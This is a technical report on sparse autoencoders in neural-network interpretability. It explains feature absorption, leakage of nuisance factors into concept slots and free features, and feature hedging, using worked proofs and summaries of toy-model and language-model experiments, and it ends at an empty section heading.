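# Feature absorption and leakage of nuisance factors in sparse autoencoders

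## Sparse autoencoders, concept slots and nuisance factors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the list of numbers a larger network computes at some layer and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions. These directions come from a dictionary of thousands or millions that the SAE has learned. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute and how, use SAEs because a person can often say what a dictionary entry responds to.

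SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, whether or not those entries match human concepts. This can lead to feature absorption, where a specific entry represents some of what a general entry would otherwise represent. It can also lead to leakage, where information ends up in a part of the dictionary where it does not belong. Both problems matter most to someone who wants to rely on a particular entry to detect or change a concept.

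### Activations and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers that a layer outputs are its activations. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer outputs a list of numbers for each token. A list of *m* numbers is a vector in *m*-dimensional space, and in many layers each number is the activation of one neuron.

Reading the list neuron by neuron rarely works. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most work on SAEs assumes instead that the network gives each factor its own direction in the space, spread over many neurons. A factor here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "starts with S" or "written in French". On this assumption,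 known as the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of factor *i* on the current input and $v_i$ is its direction.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network layer can represent more factors than it has dimensions. An *m*-dimensional space holds at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so representing more than *m* factors requires directions that overlap, an arrangement they call superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress five factors into two dimensions and recover them. When the factors were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the factors were rare, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions.

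When directions overlap, a reading along one also picks up whatever is active along its neighbours, which is called interference. Superposition still works as long as factors are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one factor is present, with strength *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three factors are present equally, the directions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from an empty one.

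### How an SAE decomposes an activation

Nobody has a list of the factors in a trained network, so an SAE has to estimate their directions from the activations alone. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros. Its second half, the decoder, turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

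Each position in *z* belongs to one feature, a learned unit of the SAE that many papers call a latent. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and a bias determine when the feature fires and how strongly, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The encoder row and decoder column need not match, and absorption depends on this. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both factors and features, but in this report factors belong to the studied network and its data, while features belong to the SAE. Whether the two correspond is an open question for every dictionary.

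Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much the error can increase in exchange for less activity. The penalty makes the problem solvable. Bricken and colleagues point out that a long vector can be recovered from a shorter one only by assuming that the long one is mostly zeros, because that assumption rules out enough of the other solutions.

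Sparse autoencoders can enforce sparsity in several ways. Some designs directly penalise L0, the number of features active on an input. The loss above uses an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the feature activations as a stand-in for that number. TopK has no penalty and instead keeps the *k* largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, preferred TopK partly because L1 shrinks every active feature towards zero, even when the right features are firing.

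Dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 features closely. A year later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. They also noted that an infinitely wide SAE that activates one feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a feature for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that features match factors.

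### Nuisance factors

The loss has no term for meaning. A factor affects it in only two ways: leaving the factor out adds squared error, which depends on how much the activations vary along the factor's direction, and representing it adds to the sparsity penalty. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues' 2024 work on SAEs. An ordinary SAE had 593 features in a cluster around one high-variance direction, although swapping in that direction's value from another input barely changed the network's output after the first token. A variant that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the network's output and later activations had two features in that cluster.

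A nuisance factor is irrelevant to the concept of interest but present in the data, where it is often correlated with that concept. Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the purpose. Suppose someone wants a feature for favourable film reviews, and most of the French reviews in the data are favourable. Being written in French is then a nuisance factor. For someone building a language detector, the language is the concept and the favourable tone is the nuisance factor. Both could train the same SAE on the same activations with the same loss.

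The simplest tool that uses labels is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read one chosen factor from activations, usually by logistic regression. Much of the research on absorption uses probes as the reference, so their limits matter. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also perform poorly when the information is present. When two rare factors share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, but Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each.

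Probes can also pick up nuisance factors. In Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 study of chess-playing models, which Shi and colleagues discuss, probes reached a score of 0.89 for castling rights on an untrained network with random weights. The probe had access to the move number and the syntax of the game transcript, both of which correlate with castling rights.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary tends to contain finer features. Where a small one has a feature for mathematics, a large one may have separate features for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting, and it is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an example from an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Instead of a single "starts with L" feature, they found two, one that fired on tokens beginning with a capital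 L and one that fired on tokens beginning with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants the general concept can use both. The researchers detect such splits with a probe limited to *k* features. If its accuracy jumps when *k* goes from one to two, the second feature represents a substantial part of the concept.

Absorption looks superficially similar. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S" and fired on most tokens that do, but not on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" fired there instead, and its decoder direction included a component along the "starts with S" direction. This left the reconstruction no worse and lowered the sparsity penalty, because one feature was active instead of two.

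After the L split, a person can state the rule that each feature follows, but absorption leaves exceptions that are hard to see. The general feature still looks like "starts with S" to anyone who inspects the tokens that activate it, and they can't tell from those tokens that "short" is missing. A user who treats the feature as a detector will get false negatives without warning.

Even when splitting is harmless, it may not be informative, because the objective can favour a finer division than the data contain. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with exactly two underlying clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two features for every penalty weight up to about 7.

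### Concept slots and free features

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary SAEs are most useful when people do not yet know what they are looking for, and less useful when they already have a concept in mind. In one evaluation they review, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers on SAE features did not beat classifiers on the raw activations. They explain that a reconstruction cannot contain more information about the input than the original activations did. Someone who wants to control a given concept must also search the dictionary for it first, and may find it split across several features.

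With concept bottleneck models, by contrast, developers list the concepts before training, and the model makes its predictions using only those concepts. This makes every unit in the bottleneck easy to interpret, but no unit represents a concept missing from the list.

A dictionary with two parts is an attempt to have both. Some features are concept slots, each reserved for one named concept and trained with labels. The rest are free features, which train without labels, as in an ordinary SAE. The code and the reconstruction become

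$$z = [\,z_{\text{concept}};\; z_{\text{free}}\,], \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{concept}}\,z_{\text{concept}} + W_{\text{free}}\,z_{\text{free}} + b.$$

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, built such a dictionary for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they had trained to answer questions about invented people. The dictionary has 10,000 free features and six slots, one for each kind of fact, such as birth city or university. They wanted to tell from one number which kind of fact the model was retrieving, and to redirect the model by editing that number. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, built a similar dictionary for image models, with slots for visible attributes such as a beard.

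The autoencoder has free features because six numbers cannot reconstruct an activation. The activation for a question about someone's birth city also reflects the question's phrasing, its length and the person's name. Yang and colleagues intend the free features to capture this remaining variation. Ideally, a nuisance factor has its own free feature, which fires when the factor is present and adds only that factor's direction. The factor then does no harm and stays out of the slots.

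Trouble begins when the nuisance factor fuses with a concept, or when the concept itself moves into the free features. The reconstruction term cannot prevent either, because it depends only on the sum of the two parts. Take an activation $x = cu + nv$, where *c* is the strength of the concept, *n* that of a nuisance factor, and *u* and *v* are their directions. In the intended solution the slot contributes *cu* and a free feature contributes *nv*. Two other solutions reconstruct *x* just as well:

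- **Bypass.** The slot contributes 0.1*cu*, and free features contribute the other 0.9*cu*. In general, bypass means that free features carry the labelled concept, so that reading or editing its slot misses part of it. Here the slot may still fire on every labelled example and look like a perfect detector, yet setting it to zero leaves nine tenths of the concept in place.
- **Contamination.** The slot contributes $c(u + 0.5v)$, and the free feature for the nuisance factor makes up the difference with $(n - 0.5c)v$. This works whenever *n* is at least half of *c*, which is to say when the nuisance factor reliably accompanies the concept. The slot now carries a nuisance factor as well as its concept, and an edit to it changes both.

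The term "leakage" covers both cases. Researchers who built these dictionaries anticipated it. Yang and colleagues penalize correlation between slots and free features, and Ding and colleagues warn that when a slot records only whether a concept is present, the concept's meaning tends to leak into the unconstrained part of the dictionary.

Bypass and contamination are separate failures, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. Earlier work on generative models, which produce data from a code, made this distinction precise. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines two properties for a unit that is supposed to control one factor, such as the size of a drawn object. The unit is *consistent* if the size stays the same whenever the unit is fixed and the rest of the code varies. It is *restricted* if varying the unit alone changes only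 the size. In a dictionary with slots, bypass is a failure of consistency, since something outside the slot changes the concept, and contamination is a failure of restrictiveness. The correspondence reverses when one varies the input and observes the code. Contamination is then a failure of consistency, since the slot's value shifts with a nuisance factor, and bypass is a failure of restrictiveness, since free features respond to the concept.

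Shu and colleagues prove that neither consistency nor restrictiveness implies the other, and that labels for a single factor guarantee only consistency. Applied to slots, this would mean that labels protect edits only against bypass and readings only against contamination. The theorem assumes a model that reproduces the data distribution exactly. SAE training does not aim for this, so labels may not guarantee even consistency in an SAE's dictionary. In practice, consistency and restrictiveness scores correlated strongly across 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, though they could not explain why. They believe this correlation led many researchers to assume that labelling a factor is enough to isolate it.

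## How sparsity makes specific features absorb general ones

Absorption follows directly from the loss that SAEs minimise. It arises most easily when two factors form a hierarchy, where one factor (the child) occurs only when the other (the parent) does. In the earlier example, "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child, because the word "short" always starts with S.

### The word "short", step by step

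The two dictionaries below represent the same two factors.

| | Encoder fires on | Decoder writes |
|---|---|---|
| General feature, no absorption | every word that starts with S | the S direction |
| Specific feature, no absorption | "short" | the "short" direction |
| General feature, with absorption | words that start with S, except "short" | the S direction |
| Specific feature, with absorption | "short" | the "short" direction plus the S direction |

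On the token "sand", the general feature fires in both dictionaries and adds the S direction. On "short", both features fire in the dictionary without absorption, and each adds its own direction. In the dictionary with absorption, only the specific feature fires, but it adds both directions, so the sum is the same.

Absorption changes both the general feature's encoder and the specific feature's decoder. If only the encoder changed, the reconstruction of "short" would lack the S direction, and if only the decoder changed, the reconstruction would include that direction twice. The general feature's decoder direction stays correct, so comparing it with a probe for the concept doesn't reveal that the feature fails to fire on "short".

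Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that activates about 59 features per token. Its general "starts with S" feature has an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S words that the feature fires on, and 1 is perfect.) On "short", this feature is replaced by one that also fires on variants such as "SHORT". The replacement's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

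The researchers then checked whether the model uses that component. They gave it a prompt that asks for a word's first letter and set one feature at a time to zero. For "short", zeroing the specific feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the probe direction from the specific feature, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The effect therefore came from the absorbed S direction rather than the rest of the "short" direction.

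*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption more broadly, in terms of sets. Under its definition, absorption occurs when the parent's feature fails to fire on a non-negligible part of the child concept. This includes cases where the general feature misses some inputs and no other feature makes up for it. The experiments on "short" rule out that explanation in that case.

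### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption pays in a simple case. Let $v_1$ be the parent's direction and $v_2$ the child's. Both have length one, they are perpendicular, and every active factor has strength exactly one. The input is $v_1$ with probability $p_{10}$ (parent alone), $v_1 + v_2$ with probability $p_{11}$ (both), and otherwise contains neither. The proof considers a family of SAEs with encoder rows $e_1, e_2$ and decoder columns $d_1, d_2$:

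$$e_1 = v_1 - \delta v_2, \qquad e_2 = v_2, \qquad d_1 = v_1, \qquad d_2 = v_2 + \delta v_1.$$

The number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Each activation is the dot product of the input with an encoder row, with negative values set to zero.

When the parent occurs alone, the activations are $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the output is $v_1$. When both factors occur, $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the output is

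$$(1-\delta)\,v_1 + (v_2 + \delta v_1) = v_1 + v_2.$$

When neither occurs, both activations are zero. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. The expected L1 cost is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

which falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the two factors ever occur together. Since absorption costs nothing in reconstruction, the size of the penalty weight λ does not matter. Any positive value favours full absorption.

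Suppose that the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%.

| δ | Mean number of active features | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with unit-norm decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

In the proof, the decoder column $d_2$ grows longer as δ rises, but SAEs with an L1 penalty usually keep decoder columns at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations. The last column of the table therefore keeps $d_2$ at length one, so the child's feature has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1. This offsets part of the reduction in the penalty, but the penalty still falls all the way to δ = 1, where it is $0.3 + 0.1\sqrt{2} \approx 0.44$.

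In this example, the general feature fires on 30% of inputs although its factor is present on 40%, so it misses a quarter of the cases. Other children can absorb the same parent, and each one reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to its own frequency.

Within this family, the number of active features falls only when absorption is complete. A penalty on that number therefore stays the same after a small step towards absorption, whereas an L1 penalty falls with every step. The proof covers only this family, so it does not show that full absorption is the best solution overall, or that training from a random start would find it.

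### What happens in trained toy models

Chanin and colleagues tested what training finds by building artificial data with four perpendicular factors in 50 dimensions and training SAEs with four features. The first factor occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature per factor. The researchers then made the second factor occur only with the first, still on 5% of inputs, and changed nothing else. An SAE trained on these data showed full absorption between the two, and the features for the other two factors stayed correct. The penalty weight was only 0.00003, which fits the proof's result that any positive weight is enough.

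Language models use superposition, so perpendicular factors are unrealistic. But absorption also appeared in a toy model with ten factors in nine dimensions, where each factor's direction overlapped slightly with all the others.

Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch so that an average of *k* features are active per input. Their data had 12 factors: a parent on 40% of inputs, a child on 60% of those, and ten independent factors on 15% each. They set *k* to 2 and found clear absorption. This is probably because an input contains 2.14 factors on average, too many for each to have its own active feature. Full absorption lowers the average number of features needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. In such SAEs, absorption improves reconstruction because it frees active features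 to represent other factors.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse absorption as an optimisation problem, without a sparsity penalty. In their example, one feature responds only to border collies while another responds to three other dog breeds. They prove that if an encoder can group the breeds under one feature, it can also group them with one breed split off. They also prove that such groupings can be partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement, so training could get stuck there. However, their analysis approximates the loss by treating factors as if they occurred one at a time, so it leaves out the saving from "short" and "starts with S" occurring together. It may help explain why absorption persists once it has formed, but the proof based on sparsity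 better explains why it forms.

### Partial absorption

In the proof, every factor has strength one. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent's feature no longer switched off completely.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Activation of the parent's feature | Activation of the child's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
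| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

In partial absorption, the child's feature adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot adjust to changes in the parent's strength. For example, an activation of 1.27 along a direction of length one adds one unit of the child and about 0.78 of the parent. The parent's feature adds the remaining 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the child's feature already adds enough of the parent, so the parent's feature turns off.

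On these inputs, the parent's feature measures how far the parent's strength exceeds 0.78. At a strength of 0.90, a user who checks only whether the feature fires would conclude that it works, although most of the parent's direction comes from elsewhere. In a dictionary with concept slots, this would allow bypass. Labels can force a slot to fire on every positive example, but labels that record only whether the concept is present do not stop a free feature for a special case from supplying most of the concept's direction.

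### Tied encoder and decoder weights

Absorption requires encoder rows that differ from their corresponding decoder columns, so one possible remedy is to force them to be equal. In toy models with a strict hierarchy, this removed absorption, and the SAE recovered the true factors. It also worked with ten factors in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

With tied weights, a feature reads and writes the same direction. A feature that writes $v_1 + v_2$ therefore fires even when the parent occurs alone, and wrongly adds the child's direction to the reconstruction. Likewise, a parent feature that reads $v_1 - v_2$ to stay off when the child is present must also write $v_1 - v_2$.

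Tying can still allow some mixtures. Two tied features along $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_1 - v_2$, scaled to length one, can together reconstruct both kinds of input exactly. When parent and child occur together, only the first feature fires. When the parent occurs alone, both features fire and their child components cancel. The L1 penalty is $\sqrt{2}$ in either case, whereas features along the true factors give 1 for the parent alone and 2 for both. The mixture therefore has the lower average penalty when the child is present on more than about 41% of the parent's occurrences. In the four-factor toy model this share was only 20%, so the tied SAE was not tested above the threshold. A single word such as "short" makes up a small share of all words that start with S, but in other hierarchies the child accounts for a larger share of the parent's occurrences.

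### Factors that are correlated but not nested

Most nuisance factors do not form a strict hierarchy with the concept of interest. In the earlier example of film reviews, most French reviews were favourable, but some were not. Absorption is still possible then, but it now has a drawback.

Chanin and colleagues tested a child that occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, and found partial absorption. The parent's feature fired at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. The child's feature fired at 1.05 with the parent and at 0.95 without it. The first three values match the dictionary from the proof with δ = 1/3 and decoder columns of length one. That dictionary would also give 1.05 for the child alone, so the trained encoder differs slightly from the one in the proof.

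Extending the proof's calculation shows what limits δ. Let $p_{01}$ be the probability that the child occurs alone. On those inputs the child's feature adds $v_2 + \delta v_1$, although only $v_2$ is present, so the squared error is $\delta^2$. The part of the loss that depends on δ is then

$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta,$$

and it is smallest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\,p_{01}},$$

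or at 1 if this exceeds 1. Absorption of correlated factors should therefore be strong when the child rarely occurs without the parent and the sparsity penalty is high. If nearly all French reviews are favourable, a "French" feature may take over part of the "favourable" direction. The "favourable" feature would then respond more weakly to French reviews than to equally favourable English ones.

The formula predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. In one toy run with 95% co-occurrence and λ = 0.005, it gives a δ of about 0.05, but the trained SAE reached about 0.4. Raising λ to 0.02 produced full absorption, with the parent's feature inactive whenever the child was present.

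Weak correlation appears to be harmless if the dictionary is large enough. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used two factors, with the second occurring on 20% of inputs that contained the first and 10% of inputs that did not. An SAE with one feature for each factor learned both correctly. The paper lists a hierarchy as a requirement for absorption, which is too strict given the result at 95%, but reasonably describes when absorption is severe.

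Even with a feature available for every factor, an SAE can fail to learn the true factors if too few features may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five features on data with five factors, an average of two of which were present per input. One factor was positively correlated with each of the other four. With a budget of two active features per input, the SAE learned the true factors. With a budget of 1.8, training started at the correct solution but moved away from it, and the features for the other four factors each took on part of the correlated factor. The researchers attribute this to the pressure to reconstruct with too few resources, and relate it to feature hedging.

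### HiPACE: when children collapse into their parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for the reverse of what happens to "short". Several child features, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared parent direction, fruit, leaving only the general feature. The paper derives the sparsity penalty above which this collapse gives a lower loss than keeping the features separate.

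Their model has a parent direction $v$ and, for each child *i*, a direction $r_i$ that distinguishes it from its siblings. All of these have length one and are perpendicular. Child *i* contributes $v + \alpha r_i$, where α sets how distinct the children are. If *k* children are active, the input is

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i.$$

The loss is the squared error plus λ for every active feature, and there are two ways to encode *x*:

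- With a separate feature for each child, *k* features fire and the reconstruction is exact. The cost is $k\lambda$.
- With one shared feature along $v$, a single feature fires with strength *k*. It misses the *k* distinguishing parts, each of which adds $\alpha^2$ to the squared error. The cost is $k\alpha^2 + \lambda$.

Setting the two costs equal gives $\lambda(k-1) = k\alpha^2$, so the boundary is

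$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Above the boundary, the shared direction has a lower loss. For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.50 with two active children, 0.375 with three, and approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. With only one active child there is no boundary, because the shared direction has the same sparsity penalty as the child's own feature and a larger error.

The first-letter task falls into this last case, since each token is only one word. The separate child features in HiPACE write $v + \alpha r_i$, the parent's direction plus something specific, and no parent feature fires alongside them. Chanin and colleagues call this full absorption. The dictionary with the lower loss has absorption in their sense below the boundary and in HiPACE's sense above it.

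A person would probably prefer a dictionary with one feature for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. This dictionary needs *k* + 1 active features for exact reconstruction, one more than with separate child features, so it never has the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the parent's feature fires with only some of the distinguishing features. They show that no λ makes this compromise better than both simpler options.

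The boundary has variants for two other designs. In Matryoshka SAEs, which also train small initial portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, the boundary falls to $\alpha^2$ if the first feature aligns with the parent. Collapse as HiPACE defines it should then begin at a lower penalty, although these SAEs reduce the kind of absorption seen with "short". For archetypal SAEs, which restrict decoder directions to averages of training activations, a rougher argument also gives a lower boundary, especially in small families.

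#### Tests on synthetic data and on a language model

Zhang and colleagues first checked the boundary on 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 synthetic inputs each. They calculated both losses for every input and recorded the penalty at which the shared direction began to give the lower loss on half of the inputs with at least two active children. The formula's largest error across the 30 combinations was about 5%. This test is limited because it compares the same two losses from which the formula is derived. It confirms that the formula can use the most common number of active children even though the number varies from input to input.

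When TopK SAEs were trained, the crossover occurred within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 combinations. All four failures involved families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent feature along with features for what distinguished the children.

The first test on a language model failed. The researchers used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and 50 families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. Before the test, they committed to measuring the share of a family's members that activate the same feature most strongly. They expected this share to fall as the predicted boundary rose, with a correlation of −0.6 or stronger, but the correlation was +0.41. They attribute much of this to family size, since any one feature is more likely to rank first in a small family. The test also presented one noun at a time and used family size in place of the number of active children,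 so it did not test the formula directly.

They then used the same families to develop another measure, based on whether the dictionary's decoder directions match the parent's direction better than the children's. They settled its definition before applying it to families they had not yet examined. With family size held constant, the measure's correlations with the predicted boundary were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, both in the expected direction. These correlations did not appear in groups of randomly chosen siblings.

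This is evidence that the dictionaries reflect the structure of word families, but it is weaker evidence for the boundary itself, because the measure differs between the two layers, both versions of it were adopted after the first measure failed, and TopK SAEs have no λ that could lie above or below a threshold. In another experiment, adding the parent's direction to the model's activations raised the model's preference for the parent category, but adding the children's directions had the same median effect, so the effect is shared across the family and not specific to a parent feature.

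### The price of keeping factors apart

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, ask what it costs to forbid such mixtures altogether. The rate is the mean number of active features and the distortion is the mean squared error. Polysemanticity is the degree to which features mix several factors. For decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ and true factor directions $v_\ell$, they define it as

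$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

*P* is zero when every feature points along a single factor, that is, when the dictionary is monosemantic. In the fully absorbed dictionary from the worked example, one decoder direction points along a single factor and the other lies halfway between parent and child, so *P* is 0.25.

Their most general theorem requires no assumptions about the data. A stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate for a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion for a given rate. This is because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set cannot beat the best of the larger set that contains it. The same would hold for any other restriction on SAEs, and the theorem allows for a stricter limit to have no effect on the best achievable rate or distortion.

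To put a number on the price, they assume that factors are perpendicular and either present or absent, that the SAE has no biases, and that its features read and write plain sums of factors. They also assume tied weights for monosemantic SAEs, but prove that this loses nothing in their setting. In a monosemantic SAE, each active feature then removes exactly one unit of error, so

$$\text{rate} + \text{distortion} = \text{mean number of factors present}.$$

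In the worked example, the mean number of factors is 0.5. A monosemantic SAE therefore needs a rate of 0.5 for perfect reconstruction, while the absorbed dictionary needs only 0.4. The theorem generalises this gap. If no monosemantic SAE can match the best mixed one at a given rate, any monosemantic SAE that matches it must have a higher rate.

They also work out when mixing factors in one feature lowers the error for three factors and a dictionary of only two features. Suppose the best monosemantic dictionary covers factors *j* and *k* and leaves out *i*, and that both features may fire at once. Replacing the feature for *j* with one that fires when *i* and *j* occur together and writes both lowers the error exactly when *j* occurs more often with *i* than without it. Correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Three independent factors that each occur on 60% of inputs meet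 the condition with no correlation. If each occurs on 1% of inputs and *i* accompanies *j* 40% of the time, the correlation is strong but the condition fails. However, independent factors that are rare almost never accompany each other half the time, so correlation remains a useful warning sign for rare factors.

To test the trade-off, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 factors in six dimensions, varying the penalty on mixing. As expected, purer features came with a higher rate or a larger error. Twenty directions in six dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so the trade-off also occurs when the proofs' assumption of perpendicular directions does not hold.

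Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is a problem of the data, and that reducing it without increasing rate or distortion requires a different training distribution. This follows within their model, but someone who needs a reliable "starts with S" feature may accept an increase, which in the worked example is one extra active feature on one in ten inputs.

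## How correlated factors get mixed into one feature

Absorption occurs between two factors that each have their own feature. When the dictionary is too small to have a feature for every factor, a feature for one factor takes on part of another that has none. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues called this effect hedging and traced it to the reconstruction error, so it can occur without a sparsity penalty.

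### The smallest case

Take two factors, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length one, and a dictionary with a single feature. B accompanies A half the time and never occurs alone, so whenever A is present the activation is either A or A + B, equally often. Suppose the feature fires at 1 in both cases. It then has to write the same direction both times, and the squared error is smallest when that direction is the average of the two inputs:

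$$d = \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 (A + B) = A + 0.5B.$$

A feature that wrote only A would reconstruct half of these inputs perfectly and have a squared error of 1 on the other half, for a mean of 0.5. A feature that wrote A + 0.5B would have a squared error of 0.25 on every input. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the mean error is lower when the feature is slightly wrong on every input than when it is very wrong on half of them.

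More of B gets mixed in if the feature can fire more strongly when B is present. Ignoring biases, the best single direction is then about A + 0.62B, with a mean error of 0.19. The encoder uses this same direction, so B is part of both the encoder and decoder weights of the feature.

B may also occur without A. Most SAEs have a decoder bias, a constant vector that they add to every reconstruction. If the feature fires at 1 exactly when A is present, the least-squares solution is

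$$d = A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\,B, \qquad b = P(B \mid \text{not } A)\,B.$$

The bracket is positive when the factors tend to occur together, zero when they are independent, and negative when they tend to exclude each other. For example, if B occurs on 10% of inputs with A and 20% of inputs without it, the bias adds 0.2B to every reconstruction, and the feature adds A − 0.1B to correct the excess B on inputs with A. Steering a model with that feature also pushes it away from B.

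In the film review example, suppose that half of the favourable reviews are in French but only a tenth of the others are. Without a feature for French, the "favourable" feature adds 0.4 of the French direction along with its own. Labels would not prevent this, because the formula is for a feature that fires on exactly the right inputs. Even a concept slot that detects its concept perfectly can have a contaminated decoder direction if the free features do not cover the nuisance factor.

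### Experiments on toy data

Chanin and colleagues trained single-feature SAEs on data containing two perpendicular factors in 50 dimensions. Factor A occurred in 25% of inputs. The table compares the formula with what the SAEs learned.

| Relation between A and B | B when A is present | B when A is absent | B component in the formula | B component in the trained feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None, but the bias writes 0.2B |
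| Hierarchy (B only with A) | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | About a quarter of the A component |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative |

In the hierarchy, the trained feature has slightly more of B than the formula gives because its activation can vary. Allowing for that raises the prediction to 0.24.

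A stronger sparsity penalty helped only with positive correlation. A feature that includes some of B also fires when B occurs alone, which adds to the penalty, and at a penalty weight of 0.1 the SAE learned A without B. In a hierarchy, B never occurs alone, so including it causes no extra firing. A negative component of B never causes extra firing either. An SAE with a second feature learned both positively and negatively correlated factors correctly, so the shortage of features caused the mixing in both cases.

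They also calculated the loss for every mixture of A and B in the previous section's example, where the parent A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child B on 10%. The loss was lowest between A and A + B, with or without an L1 penalty. Without the penalty, the minimum was at about A + 0.30B, where the mean error was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for pure A.

### Hedging in language models

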